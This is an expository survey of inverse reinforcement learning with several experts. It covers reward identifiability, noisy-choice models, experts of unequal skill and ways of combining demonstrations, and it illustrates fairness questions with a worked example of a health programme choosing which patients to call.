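# Combining the preferences of several experts into one reward in inverse reinforcement learning

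## Background: learning a reward from one expert, and the problem of several

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It represents their goal as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the IRL problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a way to find out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising, and to let a machine learn a skill by watching someone who has it.

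Learning by watching is attractive because people who do a task well often cannot explain what makes their performance good. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane, among other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down this trade-off. Engineers in that position tend to adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

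In this literature, an expert (also called a teacher, demonstrator, principal or agent) is anyone whose actions or comparisons the system learns from, skilled or not. Most methods assume only one expert. When there are several and they want different things, a system that acts on a single reward needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the experts' data, rewards or rankings into one reward or one policy. Different rules favor different experts. Where the system hands out something scarce, such as phone calls from health workers or donated food, the rule also affects who receives it.

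### Decisions, rewards and features

The usual model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). In a health programme whose staff can phone only some of its patients each week, for example, the state $s$ is everything relevant about the situation when the week starts, such as which patients are at high risk and which of them answered last time. The action $a$ is the week's call list. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action, and "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects those chances. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability to each available action in each state, and in the simplest case it puts all the probability on one action.

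Rewards arrive week after week, so comparing policies takes a total. Discounting multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a benefit ten weeks away counts for about 35% of the same benefit today. The return of a policy is the discounted total it earns on average:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\right]$$

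Nothing so far restricts the reward $r$, and an unrestricted reward has as many unknowns as there are pairs of state and action. IRL researchers therefore commonly assume that the reward is linear in a short list of measured features. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, write it as

$$r(s,a) = w\cdot\varphi(s,a)$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ lists the factors that might matter and the vector $w$ says how much each one does. In the calling programme, one feature might be the health gained from this week's calls and another the share of high-risk patients whom the callers reached. Two experts can then share the same $\varphi$ and differ only in $w$.

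Because the weights do not change over time, they come outside the sum. What remains inside is a vector of discounted feature totals, the policy's feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\varphi(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;\pi\right],\qquad V(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$$

However complicated a policy is, an expert's view of it depends only on the few numbers in $\mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under every possible $w$. The feature expectations of a mixture of policies are also easy to compute. If the programme chooses at random once, at the start, and then follows $\pi_1$ throughout with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, its feature expectations are $\lambda\mu(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\mu(\pi_2)$. Abbeel and Ng use such mixtures, and so do several of the methods for combining experts.

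### Learning from demonstrations

Ng and Russell began by characterising every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Many rewards qualify. Melo and Lopes (2021), in *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, point out that even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives, which turns the search into a linear programme.

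Abbeel and Ng found a way to copy an expert's performance without settling which reward is the right one. Their method first estimates the expert's feature expectations, $\mu_E$, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. It then builds up a collection of policies, starting from an arbitrary one. Each round looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it. When the widest margin falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Call that mixture $\tilde\pi$. For any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

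$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

so the mixture earns nearly what the expert earns, by the expert's own standard, although nobody has identified that standard. Abbeel and Ng also bound the data required: with $k$ features, $\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations suffice for the guarantee to hold with probability $1-\delta$. For two features, $\gamma=0.9$, a tolerance of one unit on a return that can reach ten, and 95% confidence, that comes to roughly 1,750. The bound covers the worst case and practice is usually kinder, but it gives some idea of why researchers are tempted to pool several people's records.

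Real demonstrations are noisy, and this is awkward for any method in which the expert must win outright. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the margin with a probability model. Many distributions over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) reproduce the expert's average feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those totals. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution has a simple form. Writing $\varphi(\tau)$ for the feature totals along a trajectory $\tau$,

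$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot\varphi(\tau)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\,w\cdot\varphi(\tau')}$$

Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. Given demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$, the log-likelihood of the weights is

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w\cdot\varphi(\tau_i)\;-\;N\log Z(w)$$

and fitting consists of finding the $w$ that makes it largest. Its slope, per demonstration, is the expert's average feature totals minus the totals that the model predicts. Climbing therefore stops exactly where the two agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again, reached by way of statistics.

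Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the 2008 model is biased towards risk when outcomes are uncertain, because entropy over whole trajectories also counts the randomness of the environment. A 2010 version by Ziebart and co-workers counts only the randomness in the expert's choices. It gives each action in a state a probability proportional to $e^{Q_w(s,a)}$, where $Q_w(s,a)$ is the discounted reward from taking the action and carrying on afterwards, with a bonus for keeping later choices random. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax or Boltzmann rule. The likelihood is the product of the action probabilities over all the choices in the data.

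Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whom they recorded for twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger study from 2024 that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

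The taxi study learned one vector of weights from 25 expert drivers, and Ziebart and colleagues call the result the drivers' "collective utility function". Using the same weights for everyone does little harm when predicting routes, and they note that an application could easily learn each user's own weights instead. A programme with a fixed number of calls cannot use individual weights in this way, because its patients all share one call list.

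### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrating is sometimes impractical. A health official cannot run a calling programme for a year to show how it should go, but can look at two summaries and say which is better. The standard model of such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Its original form, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and makes the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ equal to $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, and using a trajectory's total reward $R(\tau)$ as the score, gives

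$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}$$

The probability that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. When the rewards are equal, each option has an even chance, and as the gap grows, the probability of choosing the one with the higher reward approaches one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. They showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that the person could not compare.

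To fit a reward, let $y_k=1$ when the expert preferred the first trajectory of pair $k$ and $y_k=0$ when the expert preferred the second, and let $P_k$ be the model's probability for the first. The log-likelihood, which *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes with the sign reversed as a loss, is

$$L(w)=\sum_k \big[\,y_k\log P_k+(1-y_k)\log(1-P_k)\,\big]$$

Many versions multiply the difference in reward by a constant $\beta$, as *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. An expert with a large $\beta$ nearly always picks the better option, while one with a $\beta$ near zero picks almost at random.

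The formula for comparisons closely resembles the one for demonstrations because both can be treated as noisy choices from a set of options, as they are in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020). The set is explicit when an expert compares two clips, but when she demonstrates, it is implicit and contains everything she could have done instead. With only two trajectories available, the maximum-entropy formula becomes the Bradley–Terry formula.

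Both also inherit the assumption that the odds between two options do not change when a third becomes available. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) places this condition, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, among the axioms that single out the softmax rule. The assumption is reasonable when the options are unrelated, but less so when an expert sees a compromise as a near-substitute for her favourite, because the compromise will then draw more of her choices from the favourite than from the option she dislikes.

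### Why experts differ

Two experts in the same state may act differently for reasons unrelated to their preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) lists limited skill, resource constraints and corrupted data as reasons. Its examples are robot operators of uneven proficiency and people who rate the outputs of language models. The paper still assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward, and that each falls short of optimal behavior under that reward by at most a known amount. One person's skill can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models an expert whose estimate of the reward approaches the truth only gradually, so a nurse's records from January and June might look like the work of two people.

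An expert's choice can also depend on information that the data omit. The economists whose work Rawat and Rust survey read apparent randomness as a sign of such information. For example, a nurse who phones a patient out of turn may have heard her coughing last week. Experts can also hold false beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who do not choose their serves optimally even though there is little doubt about the reward (winning the game). The study attributes this to distorted beliefs about which serves win. Analysts who did not know the reward could have read the same choices as a preference for serving wide.

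*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) models each value as a separate component of the reward and each person as a set of weights on those components. This separates what a value means in a given setting from how much a particular person cares about it, and people can disagree about either. For example, two officials may both favour "need" but measure it differently, in which case they do not even share a $\varphi$. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) instead distinguishes hard constraints that bind every expert from preferences that vary between experts.

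Experts may differ because they stray by accident from a shared aim or because they want different things, and their behaviour alone often cannot show which. If they share an aim, combining them is an estimation problem with a right answer, and more experts should bring the estimate closer to it. Noothigattu and colleagues build their theory on this case. Each expert's weights are $w_i=w^\star+\eta_i$, a common truth plus random noise, and a policy is judged by its return under $w^\star$. They state this assumption explicitly, partly because combining "wildly divergent" rewards may produce a policy that is not coherent behaviour, and partly because without the assumption there is no standard for judging the policy. If the experts want different things, no $w^\star$ exists, and averaging is more like a political settlement than a measurement, so it is fair to ask who agreed to it.

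### Three plans for one programme

A small example lets us compare the aggregation rules on the same numbers. A health programme must adopt one of three plans: call the patients most likely to respond (plan A), call those at highest risk (plan B), or split the calls between the two groups (plan C). The two features are health gain and coverage of the high-risk group. Each plan is a policy, and the two numbers beside it are its feature expectations $\mu$, scaled so that the best value on either feature is 1. Experts 1 and 2 care only about health gain, with weights $w=(1,0)$. Expert 3 cares only about coverage, with weights $w=(0,1)$. An expert's score for a plan is the return $w\cdot\mu$.

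| Plan | Health gain | Coverage of high-risk group | Score, expert 1 | Score, expert 2 | Score, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: most likely to respond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: highest risk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: split the calls | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The example assumes that the experts disagree about values and that the weights are known. It also puts the three experts on a common scale, so that a gain of 0.1 for one counts the same as a gain of 0.1 for another, although no expert's behaviour establishes this.

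A system that had to learn these weights from the expert's choices would have much noisier information than the table gives. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$, expert 1 prefers A to B in 73% of comparisons and A to C in only 60%. With $\beta=5$, the figures are 99% and 88%. If expert 1 instead picks one plan from all three, with $\beta=1$, the choice is A 49% of the time, C 33% and B 18%.

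With one expert the programme would take the plan with the highest score, but with three experts each plan has three scores and no plan is best for everyone. Some policies can still be ruled out without weighing one expert against another. A policy is Pareto dominated when some other policy is at least as good for every expert and better for at least one, and there seems to be little reason to choose such a policy. Suppose the programme tosses a fair coin between A and B. On average the toss yields $(0.5, 0.5)$, so each expert scores 0.5. Plan C gives experts 1 and 2 a score of 0.6 and expert 3 a score of 0.5, so C dominates the coin toss. Nothing dominates C, because the two feature values of any lottery between A and B add up to 1, while those of C add up to 1.1. A and B are also undominated, since each is some expert's favourite by a clear margin. Pareto dominance therefore rules out the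 coin toss but none of the three plans.

The coin toss's one advantage was that it treated the experts equally. Fairness between experts is how evenly the chosen policy satisfies the people the system learned from. Plan A does badly here because it gives two experts everything and the third nothing. Fairness between recipients is how evenly the calls, or the health they bring, reach the patients, who may have had no part in supplying the data. If expert 3 left the panel, Plan A would satisfy every remaining expert completely and so be perfectly fair between experts, yet still no high-risk patient would get a call. The table reflects the patients' side only because someone chose to measure coverage and expert 3 happens to care about it. The experts' scores are enough to check fairness between experts, but checking fairness between recipients requires a count of calls or health gains by patient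 group, whether or not any expert gave weight to it.

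## What an expert's behaviour reveals about the reward

The three-plan example took the experts' scores as known. A system that has to infer them cannot determine them uniquely, however much data it has, because even a complete record of what an expert does in every state fits infinitely many rewards. Much of this ambiguity is harmless when the system copies one expert, but some of it becomes a serious problem when the system adds several experts' rewards together.

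### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

The zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, is the extreme case. Less obvious candidates come from moving reward about in time. Attach any number $h(s)$ to each state and replace the reward with

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s)$$

where $p$ is the transition probability. An expert with this reward gains $\gamma h(s')$ on moving to state $s'$ and pays back $h(s')$ one step later, when discounting has reduced the payment to the same $\gamma h(s')$. Gains and repayments cancel along the whole trajectory. Only $-h(s_0)$ remains, for the starting state, and no policy can affect that. The usual name for this is potential-based shaping.

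For each state, a policy supplies one number fewer than an unrestricted reward has unknowns, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. The missing number is $h(s)$. Rawat and Rust give an example for experts who follow the softmax rule, in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond a description of that behaviour.

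Shaped rewards lead to the same optimal actions only while the transition probabilities stay the same. If they change, the amounts that shaping adds and subtracts no longer cancel, and two rewards that fitted the old data equally well can make different actions optimal. Economists often resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that set the reward for leaving the story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but may mispredict what people do when conditions change.

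Multiplying a reward by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ also leaves behaviour alone. The return of every policy goes from $V$ to $aV+b/(1-\gamma)$, which preserves their order. Expert 3's scores for the three plans show this directly, with the constant here added to the score itself:

| Expert 3's scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doubled | 0 | 2 | 1 |
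| Tripled | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Doubled, plus 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In every row, expert 3 picks B, ranks C second, and is indifferent between C and a coin toss between A and B. No question about these plans, or about lotteries over them, could reveal which row is hers. A programme meant to do what she would do can use any row, since all of them lead to plan B. But when her scores are added to those of experts 1 and 2, the choice of row changes which plan has the highest total. That plan is A with her original scores, C if they are doubled, and B if they are tripled.

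The multiplier $a$ is the main problem, because each expert has her own and her behaviour doesn't show how it compares with anyone else's. The constant $b$ matters less because it raises the total for every plan equally, although it can mislead a rule that looks for the least satisfied expert. Shaping is also harmless when rewards are summed, provided all the policies start from the same state in the same environment.

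The behaviour of an expert who never makes a mistake also doesn't show how much she values the options she rejects. If expert 3 always picks B, C could be worth 0.9 to her, or 0.1. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, prove that an expert's behaviour can conceal a large difference between two policies that she does not follow. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to copy her, but a group looking for a compromise needs to know how much each member would lose by accepting a second choice.

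### What noisy choices add

Mistakes carry some of the missing information. Under the softmax rule with consistency $\beta$, the logarithm of the odds between two actions is

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=\beta\,\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big]$$

so the frequency of an error shows the size of the difference. Suppose expert 3 compares the plans in pairs with $\beta=1$. She prefers B to A 73% of the time and C to A 62% of the time. The log-odds are 1 and 0.5, which puts C halfway between the other two, as it is in the table.

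*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how much more a softmax policy reveals about the reward than a merely optimal one. If $\beta$ is fixed, a softmax policy determines the reward up to shaping and, when rewards depend on the next state, a redistribution of reward among the possible next states. A merely optimal policy determines the reward only up to transformations that preserve optimality, which are a much wider class. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), comparisons of short fragments of behaviour can reveal even more than a softmax policy, because fewer transformations leave them unchanged. One reason is that shaping adds a term for the fragment's final state, and no later step in the fragment cancels it.

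These results depend heavily on $\beta$ being fixed. Expert 3 would prefer B to A 88% of the time if she cared twice as much about coverage, or if she cared the same amount but answered twice as consistently. The data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so they can't separate strength of preference from consistency of choice. A nurse who answers less consistently at the end of a night shift will look like someone who cares less about everything. Many systems assume $\beta=1$ for all experts, which gives the more consistent experts larger inferred rewards and therefore more influence over any sum.

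Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, show how to estimate an expert's consistency, $\beta$, from her answers. If she picks the worse of two items with probability $P$, then $\ln(1/P-1)$ equals $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in value between the items. Asking every expert about the same pair puts the estimates on one scale, because the experts are assumed to share one utility function and the difference in value is therefore the same for all of them. Without that assumption, a high estimate could mean that the expert is careful or that the pair matters a lot to her. In a simulation with two experts whose true $\beta$ values were 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.061 over 100 runs.

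A system can also impose a scale by convention. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions. When there is a single reward to find, this only sets the unit. Applying it separately to people with different rewards would amount to deciding that they all care the same amount in total.

### Experts who share a reward but face different conditions

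If several experts do have the same reward, one expert's behaviour can rule out rewards that another's leaves open. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study softmax experts who face different transition probabilities or discount the future at different rates. Any reward that explains expert 1's policy has the form

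$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T^1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of noise (the inverse of $\beta$), $T^1$ holds her transition probabilities and $v_1$ can be any function of the state. Expert 2's policy gives a second expression for the same $r$, with its own free function $v_2$. Setting the two equal produces one linear equation for each pair of state and action, in $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states.

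Nobody can detect a constant added to the reward, so at best the equations leave one degree of freedom. Rolland and colleagues prove that they do so exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|\mathcal A|}} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|\mathcal A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1$$

Intuitively, a shaping term that cancels under one expert's conditions must not cancel under the other's. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as the condition requires.

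Two experts in the same environment can be enough if one is more patient than the other. The actions must then also differ enough in where they lead. Specifically, subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank $|\mathcal S|-1$.

The condition fails, however, whenever the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather or the flu season. No number of experts is then enough to identify the reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's environment. Most real programmes have variables like this. Rolland and colleagues found this problem in a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, where the firm does not control its productivity level. The matrix's rank was 552, well below the 799 needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features,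 the corresponding matrix reached its full rank of 803 and they recovered the weights exactly. IRL researchers adopt a short list of features for convenience, but the list can also resolve the ambiguity if it is right.

Partial identification of the reward is sometimes enough to find an optimal policy in new conditions. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the reward, however many experts they used. But with four experts in different winds, every reward that fitted the data also led to an optimal policy under new wind distributions.

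None of this gives a common scale for people who want different things. The equations are linear, so doubling $\lambda$ doubles the recovered reward, and Rolland and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is known and equal for the two experts. Their method is still useful when values differ, because the two "experts" can be one person before and after her circumstances change. An analyst could use records of the same nurse before and after a change in the phone system to remove the shaping from her reward, without assuming that her colleagues agree with her.

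### Experts of unequal skill

Experts who work under identical conditions can still narrow the ambiguity if some perform worse than others and there is a known limit on how much worse. In *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues work with the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards compatible with the experts' behaviour. They assume one optimal expert and several suboptimal ones, each with a known bound $\xi$ on how far her return falls below the optimal expert's.

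In the simplest example, the optimal expert takes action 1, the other expert takes action 2, and both rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal expert's behaviour shows only that $r_1\ge r_2$. If the second expert's reward is known to be at most 0.5 below the optimum, then $r_1-r_2\le 0.5$, which rules out a quarter of the remaining rewards. The optimal expert's behaviour could not provide this limit on how bad action 2 can be, because she never takes it. Similarly, a suboptimal expert adds no information in states where she acts as the optimal expert does.

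Useful bounds may be hard to get. Poiani and colleagues derive the bound $2|\gamma-\gamma'|/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma'))$ for an expert who has the same reward but a different discount factor $\gamma'$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\gamma'=0.8$, the bound is 10, which is the largest return that rewards between 0 and 1 can produce, so it excludes nothing. With $\gamma'=0.89$, it is about 1.8.

Kim and colleagues infer rewards without requiring an optimal expert. For each demonstrator $k$, they take the set of rewards under which her policy is within $\varepsilon_k$ of optimal, and then intersect these sets. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the intersection, and is certain to shrink it if she spends enough time, relative to her $\varepsilon$, on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator has tried. They prove that the remaining rewards are close to those under which the truly optimal policy is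 optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal, or if the demonstrators together cover enough of the states and actions, even if each demonstrator is poor.

They tested both cases on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, using 100 trajectories from each demonstrator, and compared the results with those of a maximum-entropy method. The figures below show how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps, so lower is better.

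| What each demonstrator knows | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $k$-th knows $k$ shortcuts | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second case no demonstrator is close to optimal, yet the intersection recovers almost everything. The maximum-entropy method barely improves, because it assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them miss most of the shortcuts. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that call for five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and misused the rest. The reward model trained with their method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with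 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant reward.

The method needs the bounds $\varepsilon_k$ as inputs. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This is workable when the task has its own performance measure, which a panel of health officials may not have.

A ranking requires less information than a numerical bound. Castro and colleagues sort demonstrators into ranks and look for weights $w$ that give everyone in a higher rank a higher $w\cdot\mu$, with the widest possible margins between ranks. On a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, the optimal policy did not reveal the difference, but demonstrators who walked along the odd rows did. The resulting policies performed at least 20% better than those from Abbeel and Ng's method. Castro and colleagues then applied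 their method to taxi drivers in Hangzhou, whom they ranked by the share of the day they spent without a passenger. It gave high value to bus stations and hospitals and, perhaps surprisingly, a fairly low value to the busy centre. This agrees with an earlier finding that the most successful drivers do not always go where demand is highest.

Time without a passenger is a plausible measure of a driver's skill at finding passengers. When Castro and colleagues turned to route choice, they had trouble finding a good ranking and often found demonstrators "improperly ranked". Removing these drivers greatly improved the results. But they judged a driver to be wrongly ranked because her behaviour did not fit the common weights, and the behaviour of a skilled driver who wanted something different from a route would not fit them either.

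### Choosing whom to ask

A system that collects comparisons can choose which expert to ask each question. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the most reliable expert is often not the best choice, because an expert who never errs reveals which option is better but not by how much. The paper's system keeps a probability distribution over the weights and picks the expert whose answer should reduce its error most. In a simulation about restaurants with three features and 21 experts, whose $\beta$ ranged from 0 to 4, this clearly beat always asking the most consistent expert. The system began with consistent experts to learn the direction of each preference, then moved to noisier ones to learn its size.

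Freedman and colleagues add the cost of asking and let the system plan several steps ahead. In their example, three professors advise on which conference's papers a student should read. One answers at random, one almost at random and one almost perfectly. Across 20 versions of the problem, a system that chose its professor earned more reward than one that got a professor at random. Like Barnett and colleagues, they assume that the experts share one reward. Barnett and colleagues leave differing tastes in restaurants to future work, and Freedman and colleagues put differing values outside their scope.

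### If the experts do not share a reward

The three plans show what happens to these methods when the assumption is false. Let the common reward put weight $t$ on health gain and $1-t$ on coverage, with $t$ between 0 and 1. Plan A then scores $t$, plan B scores $1-t$ and plan C scores $0.5+0.1t$. Experts 1 and 2 choose A, which is optimal only if $t$ is at least 5/9. Expert 3 chooses B, which is optimal only if $t$ is at most 5/11. The intersection is empty, and a larger allowance $\varepsilon$ for error changes the result as follows:

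| Allowance for each expert | Values of $t$ that survive | Best plan under them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.05 | 0.5 only | C |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | A, B or C, depending on $t$ |

With an allowance of 0.05, the method returns equal weights, which none of the three experts holds, and attributes a small mistake to each of them. Plan C may well be a sensible compromise, but the allowance was supposed to describe the experts' skill, and here the method uses it to resolve a disagreement about values. Expert 2 has no effect on the outcome because her constraint repeats expert 1's, and adding a hundred more experts like her would not change it. With an allowance of 0.5, the remaining rewards include some that favour each plan, so they give no guidance on which to choose.

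Without features, the intersection cannot be empty, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge such degenerate rewards and avoid them by selecting the surviving reward that best separates the average demonstrator from a poor baseline policy. If each plan can have any reward and the allowance is zero, the surviving rewards score A and B equally and C no higher. With a baseline that picks plans at random, the selection rule gives A and B a reward of one half each and C zero, so C ranks last even though it dominates a coin toss between A and B.

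Ratings of skill can hide the same disagreement. Suppose the programme's managers judge its officials by how many patients respond to calls. Expert 3 does badly, so they give her an allowance of 1. That excludes no value of $t$, and plan A wins as if she had never taken part. If they rank her below the others instead, the widest margin between A and B comes from weights of about $(0.71,-0.71)$, which penalise coverage of high-risk patients. If they assume A is the better plan and estimate her consistency from how often she prefers B, the formula in Freedman and colleagues' paper gives a $\beta$ of about $-1$. Their model doesn't allow a negative $\beta$, and the nearest permitted value is zero, which describes someone who answers at random and so is not worth asking.

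Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of rationality may track seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system could then stop consulting certain groups. They propose auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly a system distributes its questions. An audit might well detect a rating that follows seniority. The problem with expert 3's rating would be harder to detect, because her low score would accurately measure how often she disagrees with the managers.

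## Treating all demonstrations as if they came from one expert

The simplest way to aggregate is to pool every expert's trajectories into one dataset, ignoring who produced each one, and run ordinary IRL on it, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their 25 taxi drivers. This avoids the problem of scale because it never adds one expert's reward to another's. How good the result is depends on how the experts differ. Noothigattu and colleagues analysed the favourable case in detail.

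### Like-minded experts

Noothigattu and colleagues model a shared aim as $w_i=w^\star+\eta_i$, where the noise $\eta_i$ is drawn independently from the same distribution for every expert. Each expert acts optimally for her own $w_i$, so she can err in what she values but not in how she acts on it. For moral questions, they defend the assumption of a shared aim with an analogy that the philosopher John Rawls took from linguistics. Speakers share a grammar even though slips and distractions garble what they say, and people may likewise share moral rules that they apply imperfectly.

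The system sees one trajectory $\tau_i$ of $L$ steps from each of $n$ experts. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, or the maximum-entropy one, then returns a policy $\tilde\pi$ that nearly matches the average of their feature totals:

$$\Big\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(\tau_i)\Big\|_2\le\frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

The benchmark is a random mixture, $\pi^u$, which picks one expert at random at the start and follows her policy throughout. Theorem 3.2 of the paper assumes that $\|w^\star\|_2\le 1$ and that each of the $d$ features lies between $-1$ and 1. If

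$$n\ge\frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L\ge\log_{1/\gamma}\frac{3\sqrt d}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the returns of $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^u$ under $w^\star$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof allows an error of $\varepsilon/3$ for each of three causes: the imperfect match, the luck of seeing only one trajectory per expert, and the loss of everything after step $L$.

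With 5 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 133,000 experts and 40 steps from each. Returns here can range from about $-22$ to 22, so an error of 1 is modest. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that an earlier project collected decisions about ethical dilemmas from 1.3 million people, but a health programme doesn't have that many experts. The bound is also very conservative. In their simulations, 50 trajectories of 30 steps were enough to make the two returns nearly identical.

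The number of experts required grows in proportion to $d$. Noothigattu and colleagues note that $\varphi$ could be all but the last layer of a neural network, which makes a linear reward less restrictive than it looks. But with 500 such features, the theorem would require a hundred times as many experts as with five.

This theorem holds for any collection of weights $w_i$, so the experts need not agree. It guarantees only that pooled IRL does about as well as an expert picked at random. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) similarly conclude in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that if every demonstrator supplies the same number of trajectories, pooled IRL earns exactly the demonstrators' average return.

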